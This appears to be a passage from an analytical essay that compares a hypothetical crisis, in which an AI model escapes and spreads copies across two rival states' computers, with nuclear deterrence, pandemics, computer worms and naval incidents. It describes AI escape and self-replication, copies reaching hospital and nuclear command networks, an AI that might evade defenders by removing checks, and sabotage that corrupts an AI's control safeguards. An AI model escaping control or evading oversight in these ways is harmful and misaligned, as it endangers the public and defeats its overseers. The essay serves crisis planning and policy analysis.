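States could also create a third actor by accident. Defense analyst Iskander Rehman's Modern War Institute essay *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that feeding false data to a rival's AI could damage the safeguards that keep it under control. If so, every act of sabotage on the escalation ladder needs another possible outcome, in which the targeted AI keeps working but its owner loses control of it.

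The AI may harm both states, yet one may still refuse to cooperate because it would lose more than it gained. Suppose copies of the AI will do damage of 10 in A and 4 in B. A joint cleanup would halve both losses, but each government would lose 3 by exposing secrets. A would gain 2 overall, while B would lose 1 and refuse. If A also gave B help worth 1.5, perhaps by repairing its hospital networks, each would gain 0.5. The analyst should estimate each state's losses separately and ask whether the state facing the larger loss can compensate the other.

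### Private owners

Nuclear deterrence developed between governments that owned their weapons. In the running case, a company in A owns the model, and other companies own many of the computers it has reached. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes the leading AI companies as rivaling nation-states in their influence on global security.

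Private ownership makes it less clear what a government will defend. In a Modern War Institute essay, Rehman calls this a potential "seam" in American deterrence, because an adversary might think it could attack a private laboratory without provoking the response that an attack on a military base would bring. He suggests that Washington publicly declare some laboratories off limits. This would reduce the doubt but also give an attacker a list of the most valuable targets.

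Companies may also act without their government's knowledge. Rehman imagines a company that withholds technology in a crisis or hacks a foreign competitor. In the running case, the company could try to delete the copies from B's servers at hour 40, before telling A's government anything. A's government would then deny involvement at hour 44 while people in A were breaking into B's computers, and B might have records that prove the break-in. The analyst should therefore give the company its own row of possible moves, including moves it hides from both governments.

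An Iranian attack has shown that several governments can have a stake in one privately owned site. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The strikes interrupted financial and other services across the region.

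An American company owned the data centers that Iran struck, Gulf states hosted them, and customers in several countries lost service. If state A destroyed a similar data center to remove escaped copies of the AI system, the host state might retaliate even if state B did not. The analyst should therefore record each site's owner, host and main users. Iran's strikes came during a wider war, so they offer little evidence on whether bombing a data center would start one.

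### Copies and the missing second strike

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed the relationship between strong and weak states because a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and no defense against this is reliable. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

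Nuclear deterrence depends on an assured second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the two-state game, suppose a state that strikes loses 50 whether or not its rival also strikes, because retaliation is certain, and a state that waits loses 51 if its rival strikes. A state should then wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 50/51, or about 98 percent, compared with 1/3 in the basic AI case. When retaliation is certain, striking first barely reduces a state's losses, so even a very frightened government has little reason to do it.

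Nobody has established an AI equivalent of a nuclear force that can survive a first strike and retaliate. A company can store copies of its model's weights at many sites, which makes an attack less likely to remove the danger. If state A keeps five copies at separate sites and state B has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one survives. But a surviving copy cannot retaliate, or do anything else, without machines to run it, so copying the weights does not make A's retaliation more certain.

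Theft causes a related problem because stealing a model's weights copies them, whereas stealing a bomb leaves its owner with one fewer. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind. If B already has A's weights, bombing A's laboratories might slow A's next project but would not stop B from using the current model.

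The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage can keep a rival from making progress, and its *Refining MAIM* objects that outsiders cannot monitor the proposed red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after being attacked. MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so they argue that it needs neither assured retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

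They are right that the two schemes work differently, but that difference also means MAIM cannot rely on the main source of nuclear stability. An anonymous attack might stop a project, but the victim would not know whom to fear next. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend is a closer substitute for that source of stability.

### Damage without a clear line

A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. According to Rehman's Modern War Institute essay, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. An AI incident may do no damage, inconvenience a bank or disable a country's hospitals, and copies of the same AI system could cause all three kinds of incident within a week.

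*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, compares AI threats more to nuclear winter (the long cooling and crop failures that could follow a nuclear war) than to the explosions. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. *Against racing to AGI* adds that small AI-steered drones could cause havoc without obviously crossing any nuclear red line.

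The model should therefore use several thresholds based on effects, such as the first death, the failure of a hospital network, or the discovery of a copy on a nuclear command system. It should check them every few hours, because the crisis can worsen while both governments wait, whereas on Kahn's ladder it usually worsens when a government decides to act. If one copy in 200 reaches a hospital network, the expected number of affected hospitals passes one at about hour 76. B's cabinet might choose restraint at hour 66 and have to reconsider ten hours later, even though A has done nothing new.

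### Speed, uncertainty and inspections

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about which part of the AI competition is most dangerous. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is the long period in which states cannot judge one another's abilities or intentions. She thinks a faster and more visible move to AGI could be safer, and that AGI might help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions. Brundage thinks the main danger is speed, because it encourages companies to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do.

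Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Models improved so quickly on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2026 that Brundage's timetable looks safer to plan for.

The running case supports part of each argument. B's mistake about the cause is the kind of misreading Kreps fears, but B could know exactly how capable A's models are and still not know who ordered the intrusion. Brundage's argument helps explain why a company might let a model escape, and he also warns that hotlines may be too slow for conflicts between automated systems. An analyst can test the two arguments separately by giving B better information about A's AI in some runs and slowing the copies in others.

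Researchers also disagree about whether inspections could work for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot check compliance without learning military and commercial secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but AI is used throughout both the economy and the military. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Brundage is more hopeful. He thinks governments could track large computing clusters, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and could build a verification system based partly on that agency's model.

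Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or digital watermarks. They expect companies to join partly to keep access to valuable markets. Such a mark might help B recognize a military system, but B could conclude much less from its absence, since a government that wanted an attack to look like a company's accident would use a civilian model.

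### Replies in defense of the analogy

Nuclear strategists also had to improvise. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the present. Hendrycks and Khoja add that mutual assured destruction succeeded even though events strained its assumptions. The lack of agreed rules for AI therefore does not prove that states cannot develop them. But the hotline came 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, while B's cabinet has 30 hours between finding the intrusions and choosing a response. The history supports building institutions before a crisis, but it does not justify modeling untested ones as though they already worked.

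The analogy also holds in that data centers, like missile silos, are large and hard to hide, and Iran's strikes on data centers confirmed that a state can hit them. This is a good reason to keep nuclear-style threats in a model of a rival's AI project, but it does not apply to a system that has already escaped.

The most serious reply is that an AI crisis could involve real nuclear weapons. An essay in Lawfare argues that the most important strategic question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, whichever country develops it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on such an untested strike. He argues that even if AI fixed the current weaknesses of missile defense, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's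 territory in advance.

Fearon's argument is the better starting point for states with well-hidden forces. But B's leaders might believe Pimpale, so the analyst should include a version in which they do. Mueller argues that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to risk provoking a nuclear response, though both sides may be unsure beforehand where that threshold is. In the two-state game, a state that thinks its attack is below the threshold might accept the odds of the basic AI case when it faces those of the nuclear case.

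The escaped copies could bring nuclear forces into the crisis without anyone planning it. According to Rehman's Modern War Institute essay, the American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. If a copy reached any comparable system in B, officials might doubt both their attack warnings and their ability to respond to an attack. The model needs a separate nuclear branch from that point, including the possibility that B puts its forces on alert only because it no longer trusts its own equipment.

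### Pandemics, computer worms and naval incidents

Other analogies describe parts of the running case better than nuclear war does, and an analyst can use several at once. A pandemic is a better model of growth that no government wants. Suppose each copy creates four others before defenders remove it, and chooses its targets at random. Growth stops once owners have repaired three-quarters of the vulnerable machines. If each country has half of those machines, and owners repair all of them in A but only 40 percent in B, then 70 percent are repaired overall. Each copy still creates an average of 1.2 others, so A cannot end the outbreak alone.

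Pandemics also show why governments delay warnings. International health rules require states to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned travel from southern Africa. Similarly, A would have reason to fear that B would cut its network links to A if A admitted the problem early. The comparison fails on intent, because an AI system, unlike a virus, could change its plans on learning that people are looking for it.

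Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, are a closer technical analogy. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked files on computers in about 150 countries, including machines in British hospitals and Russia's interior ministry. A private security researcher slowed it the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The US government publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. As in the running case, there were victims in rival states, the response depended on private experts, and attribution came long after the damage. But WannaCry followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI that understood its situation might remove that check or find another way into the same computers.

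In emergency planning, the nuclear comparison is no longer about rivalry between states. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for model weights and a better safety culture among developers. Measures like these would make an escape less likely whatever A and B thought of each other, and would need no agreement between them.

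Naval incidents are the best comparison for encounters between the two governments' operators. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. If A's and B's technicians were both searching the same servers at hour 50, similar rules could require them to identify themselves, preserve evidence and stay away from nuclear command networks. The rules would bind the technicians, as the 1972 agreement bound ships' captains, but not the escaped copies, which have no commander who could agree to the rules.
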